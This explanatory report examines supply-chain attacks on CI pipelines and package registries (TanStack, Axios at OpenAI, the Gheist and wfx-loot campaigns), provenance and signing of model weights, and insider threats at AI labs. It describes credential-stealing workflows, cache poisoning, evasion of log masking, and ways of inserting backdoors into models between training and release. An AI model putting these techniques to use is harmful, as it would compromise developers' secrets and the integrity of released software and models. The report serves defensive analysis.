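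TanStack had no alerts on its releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who posted a full analysis at about 19:50. npm does not let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait hours for npm's staff to withdraw most of the packages. The malware used stolen credentials to spread to its victims' packages. Besides the two OpenAI devices, it reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

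### Where three defences would have broken the chain

None of the techniques was new. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official notice of the attack, traces the cache poisoning to research that Adnan Khan published in 2024 and the memory-reading code to a March 2025 attack on the popular workflow component tj-actions/changed-files. TanStack argues that the attacker needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped the attack.

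If TanStack had refused to build outsiders' code with the same trust as its own code, it would have stopped the attack at the first step, on the morning of 11 May, before any malware ran in its pipeline. In June 2026 GitHub changed its standard component for fetching code so that, by default, it no longer fetches code from forks under the triggers that attackers commonly exploit, though projects can switch this protection off. The heise online article *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack removed the trigger it had been using, which GitHub had been warning about for years.

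A read-only cache would have blocked the second step. The malware would have run in the size-measuring job but could not have passed anything on to the release job. GitHub introduced this restriction for less trusted workflows in June as well. Giving each job a new machine, which is otherwise good practice, would not have helped because the cache carried the malware from one machine to the next.

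The third defence is to separate publishing from building. TanStack's tests ran in a workflow that was allowed to request a publishing token, and as the maintainers point out, any code in such a workflow can request one. If the token had been available only to a separate job, on a clean runner that loaded no cache and ran no tests, the malware would have had no token to steal. This protection is less complete than the other two, because malware in the build job could still have altered the packages before the release job published them. npm's staged publishing, an optional feature introduced in May 2026, adds a further check by holding each upload until a maintainer approves it. At 19:20 a TanStack maintainer would have found dozens of unexpected versions awaiting approval after a failed run, which is hard to overlook. A single altered package in an expected release would be much easier to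 miss.

An AI lab would probably benefit most from the third defence. Few strangers can open pull requests against a lab's private training code, so the first defence matters mainly for projects the lab publishes. But malware can also enter a build through an ordinary dependency, which requires no pull request and may not require the cache.

### Axios in OpenAI's signing workflow

Six weeks before the TanStack attack, a compromised dependency, Axios, did get into a sensitive workflow at OpenAI. Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week. In late March 2026, attackers deceived its maintainer, took over his account and published two malicious versions. These versions installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the attack to a North Korean group and reports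 that the versions were removed from npm within three hours.

On 31 March, a GitHub Actions workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the two versions. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow was part of the process for signing its Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and to the material used for notarization, the Apple check an app must pass before macOS will open it without a warning. Partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the job, OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

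Revoking the old certificate at once could have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI apps or opening them for the first time, so the company gave users until 8 May to update. The certificate therefore remained valid for about four weeks while OpenAI was treating it as stolen. To limit the risk, OpenAI blocked new notarizations under it. A thief could still have signed a fake app, but macOS would have refused to open it unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI had to begin replacing certificates again in May, after the TanStack attack.

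OpenAI named a misconfigured workflow as the root cause. The workflow referred to a component by a movable tag instead of a commit hash, and it set no minimum release age for new packages. The missing minimum age seems to have mattered more. The malicious versions were available for less than three hours, so even a one-day minimum would have blocked them. A commit hash would have helped only if the pinned component also fixed the versions of the packages it used.

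OpenAI's account suggests a third weakness that the company did not list: a job that handled the signing certificate also ran packages newly downloaded from the internet. OpenAI's reassurance about the certificate depends on the order of events inside that job. Malware that stayed active until the certificate arrived might have taken it. If signing had happened in a separate job that installed nothing, the timing would not have mattered.

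### Pinning workflow components

Workflows are mostly assembled from ready-made components, which GitHub calls actions, that do things like fetch the code, install a programming language or upload the result. Each action runs inside the job and can often reach the same credentials as the job's own code. A workflow can refer to an action by a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Only a commit hash always refers to the same code, because a branch changes whenever somebody adds to it and attackers can move a tag, as they did with Trivy's actions.

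TanStack's size-measuring workflow referred to one component by tag and another by branch. Neither reference contributed to the attack, but the maintainers considered them a standing risk and later pinned all components to hashes.

Pinning a component to a hash locks only that component's own code. If that code downloads a package or calls another component by tag while it runs, the workflow is still exposed. A hash also identifies content without showing who wrote it. The malicious TanStack packages listed an extra dependency using the name of TanStack's own repository and a commit hash. The commit was in the attacker's fork, but GitHub serves commits from any fork under the original project's name, so the attacker didn't need write access to TanStack's repository. An engineer who approves a new hash should therefore check that the commit is in the project's own history.

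Pinning does not slow builds, but someone has to approve each update, including security fixes. Without pinning, updates arrive automatically when the component's author moves the tag.

### Runners attached to a lab's own hardware

GitHub rents out runners, each a new virtual machine that it destroys after one job. Many organisations also register their own machines, called self-hosted runners. An AI lab has good reason to do this, because it needs to test training code on the processors that will run it, with data that may be too large or too sensitive to send elsewhere. But a server full of GPUs is expensive, so the lab is under pressure to keep it running from one job to the next instead of wiping it. The server is also likely to be on the lab's internal network, close to the training cluster.

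Security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski demonstrated the danger on PyTorch's pipeline in 2023. The project required approval only for first-time contributors, so they first got a trivial text correction accepted. Their next pull request ran without review on one of PyTorch's self-hosted runners. Because the machine was not wiped after each job, they could stay on it and collect credentials from later, more privileged jobs. With these they could have tampered with PyTorch's releases, which AI developers around the world install. They reported the problem instead and published their account in January 2024.

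By October 2026, attackers were trying to exploit self-hosted runners on a large scale. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that used stolen GitHub tokens to plant a malicious workflow in every repository the tokens could reach. On 19 October the attackers added a job for self-hosted runners, apparently only in repositories that had one. The job searched the machine for 31 kinds of token, including keys for Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA services. It also read the settings of every running program, tried to escape its container to the host machine, and looked for cloud and Kubernetes credentials. It had several bugs and missed some of its targets. Losing a Kubernetes credential would be especially serious on a runner inside a training cluster, because a thief could use it to start jobs or read the cluster's storage, depending on its permissions.

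Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. McCarthy and Ramati found that this hold stopped every public Gheist run they checked. The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves, and the attack succeeded in both. Labs keep their training code, the code they most need to defend, in private repositories, so the hold does not protect it.

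### Malicious workflows across GitHub in autumn 2026

Gheist was one of three overlapping campaigns that used stolen GitHub credentials to add malicious workflows. They are easy to confuse, partly because *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) covers a wave of attacks from October but was published on 9 November, the day before a separate campaign began.

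| Campaign | Active from | Accounts used | Reach | Known success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, second wave | 31 August | More than 500 since 7 October | Workflow added to tens of thousands of repositories | Ran in some repositories, no total published |
| Gheist | 15 September | More than 850 | More than 13,500 branches | Blocked in public repositories, worked in private ones |
| wfx-loot | 10 November | 4,837 | Test pull requests in 61,764 repositories | Ran in at least 1,835 repositories |

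The GhostAction attackers disguised their workflow as a security audit. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) explains that the workflow copied the pipeline's secrets and searched each repository's entire history for keys, including keys to Anthropic's and OpenAI's services. Because it searched the history, deleting a key from the current code does not protect it. With one developer's account, the attackers reached 318 repositories in 16 minutes. The account still had write access to an Uber project because the developer was its original author.

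The November campaign, wfx-loot, began each attack with a harmless-looking pull request about documentation, to test whether a stolen token could write to the repository. If it could, and the repository's settings allowed it, the attacker added a script that stole secrets. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*, the script ran in 1,835 repositories. That is only 3 percent of the number tested, so "tens of thousands" is a fair description of how many repositories the attacker tried but greatly overstates how many lost secrets. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* makes the same distinction and puts the number that received the script in the thousands. The script could have run in more than 1,835 repositories, because it had settings for private ones, which outside researchers can't inspect.

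The attacker usually reversed the change within a minute and deleted the record of the run, often leaving only a gap in the workflow's run numbers. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that the script also forged passing test results to get around rules protecting a repository's main branch. It registered the compromised repository in Microsoft's Azure cloud as a trusted source of identity tokens. Workflows in that repository could then log in without a stored secret, even after the owner replaced every password and key. Identity tokens make stolen credentials less useful, but a lab that relies on them has to check which workflows its cloud accounts trust as carefully as it guards its passwords.

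Blocking the attackers' servers gave limited protection. wfx-loot switched from its own servers to the messaging service Telegram within two days. Gheist printed secrets to the workflow's log, in an encoding that GitHub's automatic masking did not recognise, and downloaded the log through GitHub. Restricting runners to approved addresses would stop the Telegram version of wfx-loot but not Gheist's method, because the runners need access to GitHub.

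### Isolation, and what it costs in speed

The least burdensome isolation measure is to give untrusted code no secrets. Code from strangers, unreviewed branches and newly updated packages can all run in jobs that have no credentials and cannot write to a shared cache. This is easy to do incompletely. TanStack's untrusted job had read-only access to the repository but could still write to the cache, and Gheist's workflow had no repository permissions but still received the secrets. Tests that work with dummy data can run without delay, but tests that need a real credential, for example to load a private model, have to wait until a person has reviewed the change. That might take ten minutes if a colleague is free, or a night if the reviewer is in another time zone.

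Separating the build from the release adds the time needed to start a second machine and copy the artifact to it. This delay is small for an ordinary package, but copying a terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A lab could avoid the copying by sending the release job only a hash of the weights to sign, but then it has to trust the machine that computed the hash.

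The release job should not load a shared cache either, and going without one adds little time. Downloading 1.1 gigabytes, the size of TanStack's poisoned cache, takes about a minute and a half at 100 megabits per second, or somewhat longer if the download consists of thousands of small files. TanStack turned off all its caches, which was reasonable in an emergency, but a lab that runs thousands of tests a day could keep caches for tests and build only its releases from scratch.

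Single-use runners are practical for most builds, since a cloud provider can have a new virtual machine ready in a minute or so. They waste much more time on GPU servers. If a test takes ten minutes, and wiping the server and reloading its software takes five, the lab loses a third of the server's working time. Wiping it once a night would take far less time, but an intruder who arrived in the morning could collect credentials from every job for the rest of the day, much as Khan and Stawinski could at PyTorch. If wiping GPU runners after each job would take up too much server time, the lab should let them run only reviewed code, keep publishing and signing credentials off them, and give them no network route to the weights of its best models.

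## What a signature or proof of origin establishes

Signatures and other proofs of origin establish narrow facts about a file, and people often take proof of one fact as proof of another. Anyone who checked the origin of the malicious TanStack packages would have found the right repository and release workflow, but the packages still stole credentials.

### Five kinds of evidence about a file

A checksum is a hash that a publisher posts next to a file. An engineer who downloads the file computes the hash again, and if the two match, she has the file that the checksum describes. This catches damaged downloads and later changes, which is why lockfiles use hashes. But the engineer has to trust whoever gave her the checksum, because anyone can compute a hash, and an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its checksum.

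A code signature also shows whose key was used to sign the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The engineer no longer has to trust the download page, but she has to trust the key's owner to guard the key and sign only what they mean to release.

A signature on an app doesn't show which code went into it. Provenance is a record of the code's claimed origin. It might show, for example, that a particular workflow built the package from the main branch of a particular repository. The build platform writes this record, so anyone relying on it has to trust the platform. PyPI accepts several kinds of attestations, which are signed statements about an artifact. A publish attestation shows only which authorised publisher uploaded a package, while SLSA provenance also identifies the original source.

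A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program and their versions. A lab can search this list after an attack, but it has to trust that the tool that compiled the list didn't miss anything. Even a complete list doesn't show whether the components are safe, because it would include a malicious package along with all the others.

A reproducible build produces the same file, bit for bit, whenever anyone builds the same source with the same tools, so people can check whether a file came from the source code its publisher points to. An engineer doesn't need to trust the publisher's pipeline, because she can repeat the build herself or rely on several independent people who have. She still has to trust the tools, since a corrupted compiler would add the same malicious code to every copy.

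### Signing without a stored key

Attackers can steal a conventional signing key from wherever it is stored. LiteLLM replaced the key for its container images after its October compromise, and it reports that it switched to keyless signing in November. Despite its name, keyless signing uses a key, but the key exists only briefly, and people later check the identity of the pipeline that used it.

To sign an artifact with Sigstore, a free public signing service, a release job first obtains an identity token from the pipeline service, the same sort of token it can use to publish. The job then creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to an identity, such as the release workflow of a particular repository. The job signs the artifact's hash and discards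 the private key. Sigstore records the signing in a public log, so that people can later confirm that it took place while the certificate was valid.

According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), PyPI can already identify the workflow that uploaded a Python package, but without the outside certificate users would have to trust PyPI to report it honestly.

A person checking the signature still has to know which identity to expect. Anyone can create a repository and get a genuine certificate for its workflows, so a valid signature from an unfamiliar repository shows very little.

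Fulcio also accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, according to Sigstore's *Security model*. Someone who steals a token before it expires can therefore obtain a genuine certificate, as the TanStack attacker did. A project's owners can spot signatures they didn't make in the public log, but only if they monitor it, as Sigstore's *Threat Model* urges. On GitHub, any workflow with the right permission can request a token, so PyPI's *Security model* advises maintainers to guard a publishing workflow as they would a publishing password.

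An entry in the public log can reveal the name of a lab's private repository and when somebody released from it. A lab can avoid this by running its own copy of the service, but it then has to protect that copy from its own administrators.

### The SLSA build levels

A pipeline's provenance record can be anywhere from easy to very hard to fake, and SLSA grades how hard. The current version, 1.2, has separate tracks for builds and source code. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels for the build track. An older version of SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4. None of these levels correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL5.

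| Level | Requirement | What it takes to forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | There is no record |
| Build L1 | A record of how the build ran, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Almost nothing |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record itself | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build L3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

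Level 1 mainly prevents mistakes, such as releasing from a commit that exists only on somebody's laptop. At Level 2, the signature reveals any change made after the build. Under the specification, Level 2 is also meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, because they can no longer pass off a forged record as an accident. Level 3 is the first to protect the build while it is running, including against insiders and stolen credentials.

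At Level 2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, because any of them can corrupt the build. At Level 3, users have to trust the platform instead. SLSA (2026) explains that projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow rather than writing their own, and whoever controls that workflow can corrupt the builds that use it. A lab that builds all its software this way should restrict changes to that workflow more tightly than changes to almost anything else it owns.

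### From a genuine record to a safe package

To conclude from its provenance that a package is safe, one has to accept four premises:

1. The record is genuine.
2. The pipeline that the record names built the artifact.
3. That pipeline built only the reviewed source.
4. The review was sound.

A signature check establishes most of the first premise. The second premise depends on how well the platform protects its records, which the SLSA levels measure.

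Provenance supports the third premise less than it seems to. The record identifies a commit, and reviewers may have read every line of it, but a build also uses compilers, caches and outside packages that they have never looked at. On GitHub, standard provenance identifies the repository that contains the workflow, but a workflow can fetch code from anywhere. Read strictly, the third premise is false for most software, even software that nobody is attacking.

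Build provenance does not support the fourth premise. If PHP had published provenance when an attacker planted code on its source server, the record would have correctly pointed to the corrupted source. SLSA's source track helps a little, because it records who was involved in a change, whether the repository's protections were on and whether the change met the project's review rules. Those records can show that two people approved a change, but not whether either of them understood it.

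The third premise failed for the TanStack packages. Their signatures were valid, and the files came from a run of TanStack's release workflow, but that run had loaded a poisoned cache and executed code that no maintainer had reviewed. Whether the first premise also failed depends on what "genuine" means. Malware requested the signature, and the workflow's own publishing step never ran, but Sigstore issued a real certificate for a real token, and every fact in the record was true.

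Early reports made the failure sound worse for SLSA than it was. Kurmi (2026), writing on the day of the attack, described the packages as carrying valid Build Level 3 provenance, and others repeated the claim. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the platform that produced them reached only Level 2. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent a build from poisoning another build's cache, reaching the platform's signing secrets or persisting into a later build, and the TanStack attack did all three.

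The argument that SLSA's top level would have stopped this attack is sound, because the attack needed the shared cache, though SLSA has an obvious interest in making that argument. Level 3 wouldn't stop every attack on a pipeline, since a Level 3 platform would still build a malicious dependency that the source code specified. SLSA also doesn't assess whether a workflow's triggers are safe, and the TanStack attacker got in through an unsafe one.

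### What provenance still excludes

Defenders of provenance reply that it is still useful, even though it does not prove that a package is safe, because it rules out easier attacks. Someone who steals a publishing password or attempts dependency confusion can upload a package, but cannot produce a record showing that the project's own pipeline built it. To get a convincing record, an attacker has to get inside the pipeline, which takes more work and leaves more traces.

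Provenance also helps investigators respond to an attack. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that investigators could audit the malicious activity during and after the compromise of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, because the project published attestations. A record that names the workflow gives investigators a place to start. In TanStack's case, it pointed to two runs that had published packages but ended in failure. According to SLSA, an alert for that combination would have exposed the attack within minutes.

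LiteLLM was compromised twice in 2026. In March, attackers uploaded releases with a stolen token. A rule requiring provenance from LiteLLM's own pipeline would have blocked those releases, but nobody could have relied on such a rule then because the project adopted identity-based publishing only afterwards (PyPI, 2026). The October release, however, would have passed a check of the pipeline's identity because the attackers had redirected the real pipeline to their own repository, as *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes.

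The defenders are right about stolen passwords, provided that somebody checks the attestations and refuses packages without them. The checker also has to compare each attestation with the expected source and workflow, since an attacker can attach a valid one from their own repository. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* suggests watching for releases that suddenly come from a different publisher. Some of these alarms will be false, because a legitimate project may move to a new repository.

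Few organisations can check every record for every dependency. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary, in which one trusted verifier examines the evidence and signs a verdict that others can use. An AI lab could do this at its internal package server, so that each new package version passes one thorough check before any laptop or training job can install it. This would also make the server an attractive target for attackers.

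### What a signature on model weights shows

A released model is usually a folder of files. The weights may fill dozens of files, and others hold the model's settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. To sign a model, a lab can hash every file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest. A server can check the files against the signed manifest before it loads the model, and refuse to start if anyone has altered, added or removed a file.

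A signature protects against someone who swaps or edits the weights after signing. Without one, for example, an intruder with write access to a public service's storage could replace the model with a backdoored version. The signature should cover the whole model folder, because a changed tokenizer or an extra Python file can do damage even if the weights stay the same.

A signature establishes almost nothing about a model's history. A lab can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data or changed the code that computed its rewards. The signature would also be valid if an engineer had uploaded the wrong checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at some point in training). A criminal can also sign a malicious model under an identity of their own.

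A provenance record for a model could fill in some of this history if it included the commit of the training code, the container image, the settings, the starting checkpoint and a hash of each dataset. A lab that discovered a poisoned dataset could then list every model trained on it. But a hash identifies a dataset without describing its contents, so the record wouldn't reveal poisoned examples that nobody had noticed before training.

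Training is also not much like a single build. A large run can last for months, stop for hardware failures and restart with different settings or a different data mixture. A single record at the end would miss most of that, so each checkpoint needs its own record, linked to the one before. Later steps need records too. If a lab quantizes a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory, the files change and the old signature no longer matches, so the lab has to sign the new version and record which model it came from.

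As with packages, the record's reliability depends on which program writes it. If the training job writes it, any researcher who can change the job's code can falsify the record. On a cluster that followed the principle of Level 3, a separate service would record which code, data and checkpoint it had given the job, and would keep the signing key where the job couldn't reach it. The service could still miss data that the job fetched over the network, which is another reason to keep training jobs off the open internet.

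### Rebuilding software, and why training is harder

Reproducible builds test the third premise. If an independent party builds the reviewed source on a clean machine and gets a different file, something other than that source went into the original. The comparison could have exposed the code that the SolarWinds intruders added during builds, and it would have exposed the malware in the TanStack packages, because the poisoned cache wouldn't have been on the second machine. SLSA describes rebuilders, who publish their own builds for people to install instead of the originals. A compromise of the original pipeline doesn't affect those builds, even when they differ from the original files.

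Most builds need work before they are reproducible. A compiler may write the date into the file or process source files in whatever order the disk returns them, and either can change the result. Such differences are harmless in themselves, but they can make tampering easier to miss. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) compared the source archive of LiteLLM's October release with the public repository and found five edited files. Four had a routine edit that also appears in legitimate releases. The fifth had one extra line, which made the build tool include a folder containing the malware. Singh was looking for tampering in a release already under suspicion, but if an automatic check reported four harmless differences in every release, people would soon ignore a fifth that was malicious.

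A rebuild doesn't expose malicious code in the source that everyone builds from, because both builders would compile the same backdoor and their copies would match.

Large training runs are much harder to reproduce than software, partly because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit, so the total is 0. During training, thousands of processors add up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on which finishes first or on how the software divides the work. Each difference alters the weights slightly, and the next step starts from those altered weights. Over hundreds of thousands of steps, two runs with the same code and data can end up with quite different weights.

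To check a model file by repeating its training run, a lab can force its software to add numbers in a fixed order, though this often slows the run. It would also need the same kind of processors in the same arrangement, and would have to replay every restart and change of settings. It would then have to pay for the whole run again, which for GPT-4 would have meant another $78 million.

Repeating only parts of a training run takes less computation than repeating all of it. Suppose a lab divides a run into 1,000 equal segments between saved checkpoints and repeats ten chosen at random, using about 1 percent of the original computation. If someone had tampered with 100 segments, the lab would have about a 65 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. If only one had been altered, the chance would be 1 percent. The lab would also have to accept small differences caused by rounding, and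 a careful attacker could try to hide a change among them. This check would not detect poisoned data, because the repeated segments would use the same data.

The smaller steps around training are easier to reproduce exactly. A lab can use a second machine to rebuild the container that holds its training code, repeat the filtering of a dataset, or convert the final checkpoint to its release format, and then compare hashes. These checks would not reveal a backdoor that the model learned in training, but they would make it much harder to add one between training and release.

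## Who counts as an insider

An approval under an authorised person's name does not establish her intent. She may have meant to do harm, misread the code or been blackmailed, or a stranger may have used her account. A lab that finds a bad change under her name has to work out which of these happened, because dismissing her would remove a malicious insider but do nothing about a stranger using her account.

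### Five kinds of insider

Nearly everyone who works at a lab could harm it through their access, and is therefore an insider. A malicious insider uses their access to do damage, perhaps for money, out of anger or for a cause. A careless insider means no harm but publishes the wrong file or leaves a password where others can find it. A coerced or recruited insider joined as an ordinary employee and later began to act for somebody who pays, persuades or threatens them. A planted insider took the job to get the access. A former insider has left but still has a working account, a copied file or valuable know-how.

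These people become dangerous at different times, so no single check catches them all. A background check might expose a planted insider before the first day, but it can't predict that somebody will blackmail an honest researcher in her third year. The categories also overlap, since a recruited employee may resign and keep an access token that still works.

Insiders can expose secrets through carelessness, without any adversary being involved. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of frontier labs, describes two such lapses at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured content management system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. Security agencies make similar mistakes. SC Media's *CISA shares postmortem of GitHub credential leak* describes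 a public repository, titled "Private-CISA", that contained the agency's code and credentials and belonged to an employee of a CISA contractor. A researcher tried to warn the owner but got no answer, and CISA learned of the leak from a journalist.

### Stolen accounts, contractors and cloud staff

An outsider who uses an employee's stolen credentials is not an insider, because the outsider intends the harm but has no authority of their own. In May 2026 GitHub discovered an intruder using an employee's device. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

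The distinction matters most after the attack. GitHub could shut out an intruder by cleaning the device and replacing every credential on it, but this would not have stopped the employee if she had been the thief, because she would have received the new credentials too.

Contractors are insiders if the lab gives them access, but another company usually hires them, checks their backgrounds and knows when they leave. If that company doesn't tell the lab about a departure, the lab may not know to revoke the contractor's access. Suppliers such as Mercor may also hold a lab's secrets on their own systems, where the lab can't close accounts or read logs.

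Staff at cloud providers are harder to classify. A data centre technician may have no account with the lab and no permission to read its files, yet be authorised to handle the machine that holds the model weights. Anthropic and some of its critics disagree about whether such people are insiders, and the answer affects whether the company has promised to protect its models against them.

### Sabotage at ByteDance, altered instructions at xAI

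In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. It confirmed this in October, after rumours had spread online, and then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance says he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources and that he tampered with its code. People describing themselves as his colleagues have anonymously accused him of altering the cluster's copy of PyTorch and stopping jobs at random. They also claim that he attended the meetings where the team tried to trace the failures, and adjusted his attacks to what he heard. ByteDance says he denied responsibility. The lawsuit is itself an accusation and does not add to the evidence against him.

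If ByteDance is right, he was a malicious insider with legitimate access to the cluster, and the harm was tampering and disruption rather than theft. The company said the sabotage affected a research project but no commercial model, and it rejected rumours that he had disrupted 8,000 processors and cost it tens of millions of dollars. Even by the company's account, the case is an example of the slow internal damage that Banerjee and Aarne excluded from their analysis of tampering. His professional record would have given no warning. In December 2024 a paper on which he was the lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

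The xAI case involved a change to a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and required no training. Such changes take effect immediately. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

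xAI called the change unauthorised, but that word can mean two things. An outsider who breaks in has no authorised access. The person who changed Grok's prompt apparently had access and broke a rule about how to use it, which makes them an insider. xAI's statement did not name the person or explain the motive, so it is unclear whether the person was malicious. An earlier change, in February 2025, had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone. On that account the February employee was careless rather than malicious, although the harm was of the same type: for a while, the model served one person's purposes instead of the company's.

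### Borrowed and leftover access

In April 2026 a group reportedly gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* attributes this to access that Anthropic had provided to an outside contractor, who was authorised to use the model. If so, the harm was unauthorised use of a restricted model. This is much less serious than theft of its weights, because the company can end such use by closing the account, whereas someone who steals the weights can keep using the model.

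The classification depends on what the group wanted and how it got the contractor's access, neither of which the essay establishes. A worker who knowingly lent an account to friends would be a malicious or at least reckless insider. If the group got in by theft or guesswork, its members were outsiders and the contractor was their victim. In either case, when a model is limited to selected organisations, its security depends on the least careful person with access.

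CrowdSec, a French security company, had private code stolen through a former employee's GitHub access. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that the company had closed his other accounts but kept his GitHub access open so that he could finish some work. CrowdSec believes the TanStack malware of 11 May had stolen a token from his laptop. On 22 May, an attacker used the token to copy about 170 private repositories. CrowdSec removed his account three days later but did not learn of the theft until the code appeared on an online forum in September.

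Nobody has suggested that the employee did anything wrong. He had authority because CrowdSec chose to let him keep it, and the intent to misuse it came from the attacker. The case therefore involves both a former insider who still had access and an outsider with stolen credentials. GitHub's intruder needed only a compromised device, while CrowdSec's also needed the company to leave a former employee's account open. A company can avoid that mistake without knowing anything about malware.

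CrowdSec's account of the harm changed within a day. On 17 September, the company stated that the leak contained no client data and no names (CrowdSec, 2026). Its fuller report on 18 September said the leak included the email addresses of 83 users, along with the names and email addresses of 51 potential investors from 2020. The leaked code also revealed how many detections CrowdSec requires before it blocks an internet address. The company says that an attacker still could not trick it into blocking a harmless address, and that it can change the thresholds. One leaked credential, for a notification service, still worked, and The Hacker News reports that somebody tried it on 17 August without getting any further. An AI lab in the same position could not limit the damage so easily, because a rival could keep using a training method it had learned from the leak.

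### How outsiders recruit insiders

None of these four cases involved a spy recruiting a lab employee, yet the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the greatest threat to algorithmic insights. Human intelligence here means attacks that work by influencing people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven kinds: bribery or persuasion, extortion, seduction, planted candidates, pressure on the whole organisation, former employees, and elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation).

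Extortion can begin when an adversary asks an employee for a small, seemingly harmless favour, such as sending an internal document that is only slightly confidential. Once she has sent it, he tells her that she has committed a serious breach, perhaps a crime, and threatens to report her unless she continues. The threat turns a careless insider into a coerced one. A lab that punishes every small mistake severely makes this threat more convincing, because she has more to lose by admitting the first favour.

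Elicitation can lead employees to reveal secrets without realising it. A stranger at a conference dinner might confidently state something wrong about how models handle long documents, and a researcher might correct him with a detail her lab has never published. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider AI researchers especially vulnerable to this because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. Similarly, a former employee may use a method at a new job without realising that it was confidential. Others take files deliberately, as US prosecutors alleged in the Google trade-secrets case.

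An adversary can also pressure the organisation itself. An investment or grant may look innocent at first but later give the funder a way to demand access. Screening junior staff would not help, because the company's leaders would be the ones granting access.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that their experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every resource level, including amateurs. That rating seems right for elicitation and for former employees, where the attacker needs little more than a conversation. It is much less plausible for planted candidates, whom an adversary may have to train for years. The rating is hard to confirm from public records because companies have good reasons to keep insider cases quiet and the best-run operations are never discovered.

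### Fraudulent remote hires

The best-documented planted employees are North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities. A helper in the United States typically receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the overseas worker appears to be logging in from there. In June 2025 the US Justice Department described schemes that had placed such workers at more than 100 American companies. One of these companies was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A member of one scheme opened the contractor's files from abroad, including export-controlled technical data.

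Most of these workers seem to want the salary, which helps fund the North Korean state. But a worker who took the job for the wages still has a developer's access, and can later decide to misuse it. The FBI has warned that some copy their employer's code and demand a ransom for it.

Most of the evidence about AI companies concerns job applications. Okta, an identity-management company, reported in September 2025 that it had linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 job interviews at about 5,000 companies, and had seen a marked increase in interviews at AI companies since 2023. These figures show how often the workers tried to get hired, but not how often they succeeded. The defence contractor's case is a clearer warning for AI labs, although the contractor does not train frontier models.

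A state that wanted a frontier lab's secrets would probably use someone with a real identity rather than a worker with a false one. It could choose a talented student with a genuine degree, help her become a strong candidate and wait for her to be promoted. Identity checks, which can catch applicants who lie about who they are, would not catch her because everything on her application would be true.

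### Can a lab leave sophisticated insiders out?

Anthropic introduced the protections in its ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could substantially help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Since May 2025, the standard's threat model, which sets out the attackers Anthropic intends to stop, has excluded "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders". Before that, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

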